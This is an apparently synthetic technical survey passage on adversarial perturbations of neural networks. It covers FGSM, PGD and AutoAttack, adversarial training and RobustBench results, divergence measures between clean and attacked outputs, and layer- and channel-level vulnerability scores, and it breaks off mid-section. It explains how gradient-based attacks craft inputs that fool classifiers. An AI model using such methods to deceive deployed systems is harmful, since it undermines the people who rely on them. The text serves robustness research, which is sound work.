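# Measuring how vulnerable each layer and channel of a neural network is to adversarial perturbation

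## Adversarial inputs, layers and channels

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, chosen to make the network err. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers usually measure this weakness for the whole network, by counting the test images it still classifies correctly under attack. A smaller body of work compares the network's computation on the original and altered images, and gives each layer, or each channel within a layer, a vulnerability score for its part in the failure. Most of this work uses image classifiers, where attacks and tests are best established.

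### How attacks find adversarial inputs

Let x be a clean input that the network labels correctly, and let x' = x + δ, where δ is a perturbation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count x' as adversarial if the network gives it a wrong label, it lies within a distance ε of x, and every pixel value is in the permitted range. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The most common measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input.

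The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. The usual perturbation budget, 8/255, lets an attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

That last freedom matters more than the 3%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a single unit that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who knows the weights can move every input number by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Every change then raises the sum, which grows by εmn if the weights have average size m. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Random noise of the same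 strength mostly cancels out and would typically shift the sum by less than 2m.

The same paper turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL holds, for each input number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute the gradient. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and moves every input number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

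FGSM treats the loss as if it rose along a straight line, which in a deep network it may not do for long. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves any number outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. Extra steps made the attack stronger against one of their CIFAR-10 networks, which they had trained to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of test images correctly with no attack, 56.1%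 under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD can still miss adversarial inputs. Croce and Hein traced the failures to its fixed step size and to the standard loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network's confidence in its prediction is extremely high. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test. It runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest adversarial input. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

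The difference shows up even on a few dozen images. *RobustBench*, a benchmark with its own software package by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes an example that tests one well-known defended network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 58% of them correctly under plain PGD, but 52% under the two improved versions of PGD from AutoAttack, run without AutoAttack's other two attacks.

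### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a different attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. The measured value can be far too high if the defence causes gradient masking, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient but does not remove the network's vulnerability. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used attacks adapted to one defence to reduce its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

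The main defence that has held up is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one objective:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each image within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those perturbed images.

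Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM on MNIST and cut the error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is large, a network trained this way fits the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. They trained with PGD instead. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the common ten-step PGD attack makes each training step use about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

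RobustBench keeps a public leaderboard, which records the AutoAttack result for each network and replaces it where someone has found a stronger attack. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | clean images only | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | adversarial, by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
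| PreActResNet-18 | adversarial, with 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All four are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. The first number in a name gives the depth, and in the WideResNets the second gives the width. The network in the last row, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is the current leader, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.28%, for a version of the same network with an added filtering step, which it names as the most robust. That figure was measured with AutoAttack, and an attack adapted to the filter lowers it to 73.10%.

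Most defended networks are much less robust than the leader. The 98 that Bunzel counted average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% clean accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. For a small network trained with little compute, about 50% robust accuracy is a good result in late 2026. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18.

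Perfect robustness at this budget is probably out of reach for both networks and people. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and its training set. In a small study, they also showed people the images that fooled their best network. They estimated from the results that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because the attack sometimes alters an image so much that its original label no longer fits. The best network is 26 points short of a perfect score but, if that estimate is right, only about 16 points short of human performance.

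### What lies between the input and the label

One of the networks in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments is small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer is convolutional, which means it slides a filter (a small grid of learned weights) across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. This grid is also 28 by 28 if the layer pads the edges. The layer has two filters and so two channels, and its activations for one image are the 1,568 numbers in those channels.

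A pooling step then keeps the largest number in every 2-by-2 block, which shrinks each channel to 14 by 14. The second convolutional layer has four filters, each applied to both of these channels, and a second pooling step leaves four channels of 7 by 7. A layer of 64 units combines those 196 numbers. The last layer turns the 64 results into ten logits, one raw score per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest logit.

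The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Together they form the output distribution, and measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence compare two such distributions. Multiplying the three logits by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the first probability to 0.999999998. Such overconfidence leaves plain PGD without a gradient. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions therefore uses a ratio of logit differences, which here is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67, both before and after the multiplication.

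To study a particular layer, one cuts the network just behind it. In the notation of Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, g_A is everything from the input up to and including the chosen layer, and g_B is everything after it:

f(x) = g_B(g_A(x))

The output f(x) is the vector of logits. The activations at the cut are h = g_A(x) for the clean input and h' = g_A(x') for the adversarial one. If the cut in the digit network comes right after the first convolution, h consists of two 28-by-28 grids, and g_B is the pooling, the second convolution and the rest of the network. Moving the cut later puts more of the network into g_A but doesn't change f.

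### Why one figure is not enough

Coppola and Lee trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network with 16 channels in its first layer, on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 92.27% accuracy on the clean test set, but under the stronger form of PGD from AutoAttack it misclassified every image it had previously classified correctly. A few bad filters in the first layer could produce this result, as could a small error that grew steadily over all twenty layers. Coppola and Lee note that researchers still disagree about how adversarial perturbations make otherwise accurate networks fail, and a single accuracy figure can do little to settle the question.

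There is also a practical reason to measure the vulnerability of individual layers. Adversarial training normally adjusts every weight in the network. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024) blame this for some of the errors that adversarially trained networks make on clean images and for their tendency to overfit. If a few layers cause most of the vulnerability, one could retrain only those, but one would first have to identify them.

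Scores for layers and channels can show how much a layer's or channel's activations change when the input changes from x to x', how much the network's output depends on that layer or channel, and whether changing it makes the network more robust.

Movement is the easiest to measure. It takes one pass with the clean input, one with the adversarial input, and a distance between h and h'. But a part can move a long way with little effect on the output. Suppose a logit equals 0.01a + 2b, where a and b are the activations of two channels, and an attack raises a by 10 and b by 0.5. Channel a moves twenty times as far as b but adds only 0.1 to the logit, while b adds 1. Coppola and Lee make this objection to earlier channel scores, which in their view show that a channel's activations vary with the perturbation but not that the channel makes the network fail. They measure how much the output depends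 on a channel by altering its activations at the cut, running g_B on the result and checking how the logits change.

A channel that passes on most of the damage may still be the wrong one to repair, because the attacker can respond. The perturbation δ was optimised against one particular network. If channel b is retrained so that its output barely changes, a new run of PGD will search for a perturbation that works through a or some other route. Testing whether robust accuracy has risen therefore requires running the attack again on the changed network. Gopal and colleagues tested their layer score in this way. They retrained only the highest-scoring layers and compared the gain with that from retraining randomly chosen layers.

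## Comparing a network's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs

Measuring how much a layer or channel contributes to a failure first requires a measure of how much the network's output changed. The simplest is accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. It reflects only the labels that an attack turned from right to wrong. For a single image it can only be zero or one, so an attack that lowers the correct class's probability from 99% to 51% gives a drop of zero.

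Measures of output divergence compare the full distributions instead. Let p be the output distribution for the clean input x and p' the one for the adversarial input x'. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖p') = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p'ᵢ)

KL(p‖p') is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when computed with natural logarithms. It weights each class by its clean probability, so classes that were very unlikely on the clean input contribute little. The reverse divergence, KL(p'‖p), weights each class by its adversarial probability and reacts more strongly when an attack raises the probability of an unlikely class. Neither has an upper limit, and KL can even be infinite, as Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. This happens if the second distribution gives zero probability to a class that has a nonzero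 probability in the first. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero in theory, but a computer can round very small ones to zero.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average m = (p + p')/2:

JS(p, p') = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(p'‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Maloyan uses it for language models because the values stay finite and comparable across models. Once two distributions barely overlap, JS is close to its maximum and hardly grows as they move further apart. For small changes, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence.

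The Euclidean distance between logits, ‖z' − z‖, is computed before the softmax. It treats all classes alike, including those with tiny probabilities. The channel scores of Coppola and Lee also use logits. But the distance includes changes that don't affect the probabilities. For example, adding 5 to each of ten logits gives a distance of about 15.8 but leaves every probability the same. Subtracting each output's mean logit from its logits before comparing them fixes this, but the distance still depends on scale. Doubling both sets of logits doubles the distance without changing any predicted label.

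### Three worked examples

A change that is large by one measure can be small by another. The table shows each measure for three changes in a two-class output, with the logits centred on zero. Each row gives the probability of one class before and after the attack, and the other class has the remaining probability.

| Change in one class | KL(p‖p') | KL(p'‖p) | JS | Logit distance | Label changes? |
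|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.06 | yes |
| 0.99 to 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.098 | 2.65 | no |
| 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 0.0003 | 4.89 | no |

The first change flips the label with very little KL divergence, because the two labels had nearly equal probabilities to begin with. The second has a KL divergence nearly 400 times as large but doesn't change the label. A measure based only on labels would rank the two changes in the opposite order.

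In the third row a class becomes a thousand times more probable, yet the KL divergence is about the same as for the near-tie in the first row. This change is the largest only by logit distance. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, describes the same effect, in which a substantial shift in log-odds can add little KL if it falls on a branch with very little probability. Such a change seldom matters for an image classifier, but it could make a language model that answers a million queries a day give a thousand harmful answers instead of one.

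### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality says how much any probability can change for a given KL divergence. For every set A of possible outputs,

|p(A) − p'(A)| ≤ √( KL(p‖p') / 2 )

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), an October paper on language models, proves it in two steps. The proof first merges all outputs in A into one outcome and all others into a second, which cannot increase the KL divergence. It then shows that the divergence between these two-outcome distributions is at least 2(a − b)², where a and b are the probabilities of A before and after. The divergence minus 2(a − b)² has the derivative (b − a)(1/(b(1 − b)) − 4) with respect to b. Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, this difference decreases until b reaches a, where it is zero, and increases afterwards.

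In the first row of the table, the inequality is almost exact because √(0.0008/2) is 0.02, which is how much the probability changed. In the third row, the inequality allows a change of 0.022, but the probability rose by only 0.001. Since it started at one in a million, that is still a thousandfold rise, and a rise of 0.022 would be 22,000-fold. The inequality limits the difference between two probabilities but not their ratio.

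A sharper inequality lowers the limit on the final probability but still doesn't limit the ratio of final to initial probability. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that working with the two-outcome KL directly gives much tighter limits at small probabilities. In the third row, this would cap the final probability at about 0.001 instead of 0.022. But as a approaches zero, the KL for a change from a to b approaches −ln(1 − b), which is roughly b when b is small. A class can therefore reach a probability of one in a thousand with a KL of about 0.001 nats, whether it started at one in a million or one in a billion.

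Comparing outputs is more complicated for language models because they produce a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers usually compare the next-token distributions at each position of one fixed reference answer and average the divergences. Maloyan notes that Pinsker's inequality applies to distributions over whole answers, so it does not directly turn this average into a limit on the probability of a bad answer. One obstacle is that the divergences at successive tokens add up. Even if the average were 0.001 nats along every possible answer, a 200-token answer would accumulate 0.2 nats, enough for Pinsker's inequality to allow a change of 32 percentage points. The other obstacle is that a single reference answer may miss the contexts where the two models differ most.

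### When divergence turns into changed labels

The best measurements of how divergence relates to changed decisions come from work on compression, not adversarial attacks. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) made 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open language models, ran each copy and its original on the same text, and counted how often the most probable next token differed. The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The share of changed tokens divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

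The rate of changed tokens scales with the square root of KL divergence. If a perturbation moves the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, but KL grows with ε². The ratio between the rate of changed tokens and the square root of KL also varied fourfold between models and texts, mainly because KL is averaged over tokens and, on some texts, a few tokens account for most of it. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. Across different models and texts, KL was lower for the copy with more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. For copies of one model on one text, the KL figure was just 0.2%.

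The ratio near one probably does not hold for adversarial inputs. Compression narrowed the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it widened it, much as random noise would. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to make the two tokens swap ranks, so it should change more labels for the same total variation.

Felicio also proves that, for any kind of change, a label can flip only if the total variation is at least half the margin, the difference between the two highest clean probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a flip therefore requires a KL divergence of at least half the squared margin. For the 0.99 prediction in the table, the margin is 0.98 and the threshold is 0.48 nats, so a divergence of 0.31 nats could not have changed the label. For the 0.51 prediction, the threshold is 0.0002 nats. A divergence is therefore easier to interpret when the image's margin is reported with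 it.

A network's labels can change without its accuracy falling, because some changes correct mistakes. Divergence from the clean output measures only how much the network's behaviour changed. Felicio compared two methods of pruning (removing weights) on Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One method lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

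### The small-perturbation formula

For small perturbations, KL divergence takes a form that links the output to the layers inside. Suppose an attack changes the logits from z to z + v. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives an exact expression, which also appears in *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026):

KL(p‖p') = ln( Σᵢ pᵢ exp(vᵢ) ) − Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

Expanding the logarithm for small v, the terms proportional to v cancel. What remains, to second order, is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its clean probability:

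KL(p‖p') ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)² = ½ vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v

Here v̄ is the weighted average of the changes, and diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last step brings in the input. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes: each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one input number changes. For a small perturbation δ the logits change by about Jδ, so

KL(p‖p') ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ

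Doubling a perturbation roughly quadruples the divergence. Shifting all logits equally produces no divergence, because the logit changes then have zero variance. With two classes, the formula reduces to ½p(1 − p) times the squared change in the gap between the logits, so the same change produces the most divergence at p = ½ and almost none when the network is almost certain.

The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ multiplies a vector's length by at most one half. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* uses this to show that the KL divergence is at most ‖v‖²/4 for logit changes v of any size. A small logit distance therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the reverse does not hold. In the first row of the table, the actual divergence matches the limit of 0.0008 nats, but in the third row the limit is about 6 nats, some 6,000 times the actual value.

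The divergence has no first-order term, so its gradient is zero at δ = 0, and a gradient-based attack that tries to maximise it has to start slightly away from x. The ordinary training loss doesn't have this problem, because it compares the output with the correct label rather than with the network's own clean output.

### The same formula at an inner layer

Now cut the network just behind some layer, so that g_B is everything after the cut. The attack changes the activations there by Δh = h' − h. If J_B is the Jacobian of g_B, with the slopes of the logits in relation to these activations, the derivation gives

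KL(p‖p') ≈ ½ Δhᵀ J_Bᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_B Δh

The length of Δh is the activation shift. The matrix between the two copies of Δh is the downstream sensitivity, which depends only on the clean input and the part of the network after the cut. Output divergence combines the two, and it depends on the direction of Δh as well as its length, because even a large shift produces no divergence if the later layers map it to no change in the logits.

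In the earlier example, the logit is 0.01a + 2b, and a rises by 10 and b by 0.5. Suppose a second logit stays fixed and both classes start at probability ½. The formula then gives a divergence of 0.00125 nats for the change in a alone and 0.125 for the change in b alone, a hundred times as much. Both changes together give 0.151, which is more than the sum of the two, because the formula squares the total change in the logit and so produces a cross term that depends on both channels. Scores for single channels therefore need not add up to the divergence of the whole network.

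Moving the cut to a later layer changes both Δh and J_B but not the left side of the formula. When the adversarial input runs through the whole network, the output divergence is the same wherever the cut is made, so one cannot use it to rank layers without also intervening at a particular layer.

If such an intervention starts from an output that already differs from the reference, the divergence has a first-order term again. *ROSE* (2026), which edits facts stored in models that handle text and images, derives this term for a shift at an inner layer and shows that it is proportional to both the shift and the existing gap between the output and the target. The same applies to moving a layer's activations from their adversarial values back towards the clean ones. Small repairs can therefore have a noticeable effect, unlike small disturbances of the clean computation, which have almost none.

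### Where the approximation fails

The most obvious limit of the second-order formula is that it fails for large changes in the output. In Felicio's tests with random noise, KL followed the formula up to about 0.25 nats. A successful attack on a confident prediction produces a much larger divergence. If the correct class falls from 99% to 1%, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats, but the formula gives 0.42. The formula's estimate is too low because its weights come from the clean output, where the class predicted after the attack had almost no probability. The same error appears in the third row of the table, where the formula gives about 0.00002 nats instead of 0.001.

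The Jacobian can also change between x and the perturbed input. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. The Jacobian at x describes the network only while the same units stay on, and a perturbation that uses the full budget can switch many of them on or off.

The formula fails in a more misleading way when the network is overconfident. Multiplying the logits 4, 2 and 1 by ten does not change any predicted label, but it lowers the formula's value by a factor of about 640,000 for a perturbation that moves only the first logit. The network then looks far more stable at that image, even though an attacker needs the same perturbation as before to change the label.

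### Two measures for whole networks

An early attempt to turn output divergence into a robustness score dates from 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Yu, Qin and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, searched within the perturbation budget for the input that maximises the KL divergence from the clean output, and took the inverse:

ψ(x) = 1 / max over δ of KL( P(x) ‖ P(x + δ) )

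A high ψ means the prediction stays stable. The search uses gradient ascent, so it is itself an attack, and if it misses the worst perturbation, ψ comes out too high.

With ordinary softmax outputs, the score depended heavily on the scale of the logits. One undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 0.96. Multiplying the weights and biases of its logit layer by 100 lowered the score to 0.012, and dividing them by 100 raised it to 1,678, though neither change altered any predicted label. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with a normalisation that divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, adds one to each, and rescales the results to sum to one. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and so do 40, 20 and 10. With this normalisation, the three versions of the network scored 58.3, 59.5 and 57.9. Unlike softmax, however, the normalisation gives different results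 when a constant is added to all logits. AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences does not have this flaw.

The normalised score exposed two defences that had fooled the usual tests. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the C&W attack (named after Carlini and Wagner) works on the logits and so avoids the flat regions of the softmax:

| Defence | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, 30-step PGD | Accuracy, 30-step C&W | ψ |
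|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| defensive distillation | 72.6% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
| gradient inhibition | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| adversarial training with PGD | 55.7% | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

Distillation and gradient inhibition are cases of gradient masking. Under PGD, both look far more robust than adversarial training, but their ψ is close to that of the undefended network, and results under the C&W attack confirm that this apparent robustness is misleading.

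Within each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, ψ correctly ordered the undefended, mildly defended and adversarially trained networks. It did not rank networks reliably across architectures, although Yu and colleagues also present it as a uniform scale for networks of different structure. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 44.3% accuracy under PGD with a ψ of 162.7, while a simpler convolutional network kept 39.6% with a higher ψ.

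*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) measures robustness without searching for adversarial inputs. It starts from the small-perturbation formula and calls the central matrix, F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the Fisher information of the output with respect to the input. The largest eigenvalue, ‖F(x)‖, measures how fast the divergence grows in the worst direction. F would have more than 150,000 rows for a 224-by-224 colour image, but its rank is at most the number of classes, so a 10-by-10 matrix with the same largest eigenvalue is enough for CIFAR-10. A network's robustness score is the average over 500 images of either ‖F(x)‖, where lower is better, or 1/‖F(x)‖, where higher is better.

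The paper reports a strong correlation with adversarial vulnerability. Its main comparison covers four networks, which Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial inputs from the C&W attack:

| Network | Average ‖F‖ | Average 1/‖F‖ | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
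| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The average of 1/‖F‖ puts the networks in the same order as the C&W attack does. For the average of ‖F‖, the rank correlation comes to 0.8 with C&W success and only 0.4 with PGD success, but four networks are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure. The correlation coefficients of 0.80 to 0.90 that the paper reports relate 1/‖F‖ to the Lipschitz constant, another gradient-based measure, not to attack success.

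Adversarial training with C&W on a ResNet18 lowered the average of ‖F‖ by 66% and the success rate of C&W attacks by 68%, from 93.64% to 29.60%. The success rate of 20-step PGD fell by only 13%, to 86.67%. The drop in ‖F‖ was thus close to the drop in success for the attack used in training, but it did not reflect how vulnerable the network remained to PGD.

The averages of ‖F‖ and 1/‖F‖ can also lead to opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet18's average ‖F‖ was 5.95 on medical images and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the medical classifier is more fragile. But the average 1/‖F‖ was 36.28 on medical images and 5.69 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that it is more robust. The success rates of the C&W attack, 37% on medical images and 62% on CIFAR-100, support the second conclusion. A few images can dominate the average of 1/‖F‖, because ‖F‖ is close to zero where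 the network is nearly certain, which makes 1/‖F‖ very large. This may explain VGG16's score of 97,685.6. Zhang and colleagues interpret small values of ‖F‖ at confident predictions as a sign of stability, but the effect of rescaling the logits shows that confidence alone can produce them.

Their theory also mispredicts the robustness of VGG16. They rank the four architectures by multiplying limits on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. This puts VGG16 second to last, but in the measurements it was the most robust by every criterion. They also measured the error of the small-perturbation formula on these networks, found values of 0.00003 to 0.0017, and concluded that these were negligible. However, they compared the errors with ‖F‖ rather than with the divergence, so the error relative to the divergence remains unknown.

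Computing the average of ‖F‖ requires no attacks, but on 500 CIFAR-100 images with a ResNet18, it took about three times as long as running PGD. Zhang and colleagues have not yet applied the measure to the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, where AutoAttack results would provide a harder test.

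## Measuring how far each layer's activations move

The activation shift, ‖h' − h‖, has a separate value at each layer, unlike output divergence, which has one value for the whole network and so cannot rank layers by itself. Once an attack has produced the adversarial input, measuring the shift takes almost no further computation. Several published layer vulnerability scores consist of this shift and a rule for making it comparable between layers.

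### Two forward passes and a distance

The measurement needs a batch of clean inputs and an attack that produces their adversarial versions. One forward pass with the clean batch gives the activations h of every layer, and another with the adversarial batch gives h'. A layer's shift is the length of h' − h for each input, averaged over the batch. The attack takes most of the computation, since ten-step PGD needs ten forward and ten backward passes. The network has to run in evaluation mode because many networks switch off random units (dropout) in training mode, so even two passes with the same clean input would show a shift.

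Raw lengths of shifts are hard to compare across layers because layers differ in size. The first layer of the ResNet-20 that Coppola and Lee studied has 16 channels of 32 by 32, or 16,384 activations, while the last has ten logits. If an attack moved each value by 0.1, the length of the shift would be 12.8 in the first layer and 0.32 in the logits.

The usual remedy is the relative shift, which divides by the length of the clean activations:

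r = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

A value of 0.1 means that the activations moved by a tenth of their clean length. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) calls this the perturbation level. Panda (2020), in *QUANOS*, names it Adversarial Noise Sensitivity (ANS). It is also the comparison measure in the Layer Sustainability Analysis (LSA) of Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, call it the Layer Vulnerability Score (LVS) and add 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The formula is otherwise the same in all four, but the attacks and data differ, so the values are not comparable across papers:

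| Name | Attack | Data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation level | iterative FGSM, 16/255 | 30 ImageNet photographs | Inception v3 |
| ANS | FGSM, 0.05 | 1,000 to 2,000 training images | VGG-19, ResNet-18 |
| LSA comparison measure | FGSM, PGD and random noise | 2D points, digits, CIFAR-10 | four, from a small perceptron to a WideResNet |
| LVS | ten-step PGD, up to 0.3 | network-traffic records, in batches of 64 | two hidden layers |

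The 2017 paper shows why it helps to measure activations inside the network. One of its denoisers, which learned to restore the original pixels, reduced the average pixel error of strongly perturbed images from 0.0437 to 0.0164. Accuracy nevertheless stayed at about 14%, because the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer. At the final layer, the relative shift was almost as large as without the denoiser. Another denoiser learned to restore the logits instead. Its images had more pixel error than the adversarial ones, but the relative shift at the final layer fell to about the level that random noise causes, and accuracy rose to 69%. The attacker in these tests did not know about the denoisers, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attack.

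Relative shift has no upper limit. If the adversarial activations have the same length as the clean ones but are at a right angle to them, r is about 1.41. This matters because Panda uses the score to set each layer's numerical precision. A 16-bit layer loses 16 · ANS bits, rounded, so scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 leave 5, 10 and 2 bits. A score well above 1, such as 1.41, would leave a negative number of bits.

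The relative shift also depends on whether one records activations before or after a ReLU. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so it can raise a relative measure only by shrinking the clean activations by a larger factor than the shift. Suppose two activations are 1 and −3, and an attack raises the first to 1.5. The distance moved is 0.5 both before and after the ReLU, but the relative shift rises from 0.16 to 0.5 because the ReLU sets the −3 to zero. A profile that mixes measurements from before and after ReLUs will therefore zigzag even if no layer lengthens the shift. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports this pattern in its sensitivity ratios, which rise sharply at ReLU layers and fall at convolutional ones, but it concludes that ReLUs cause the amplification.

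Khalooei and colleagues average the relative shifts over all layers and inputs, and list a layer as vulnerable if its shift exceeds this average by more than η standard deviations, where the user tunes η for each network. The list therefore only compares layers within the same network. In a network with four layers, such as the smallest one they tested, no layer's average can exceed the overall average by more than 1.73 standard deviations, so with η = 2 the list would be empty however fragile the network was.

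Khalooei and colleagues also measured the shifts that random noise causes. Adversarial perturbations caused larger shifts than noise did, and PGD caused larger shifts than FGSM. But in a VGG network, the curves for noise and attacks rose and fell at similar layers, so part of the layer-by-layer profile reflects how the layers respond to any disturbance.

### Shift inherited from earlier layers

Under attack, the activations a layer receives have already moved. A layer that copied its input would have the same relative shift as the layer before it, even though deleting the copying layer would change nothing. A layer can therefore score high because of shifts that arose earlier in the network.

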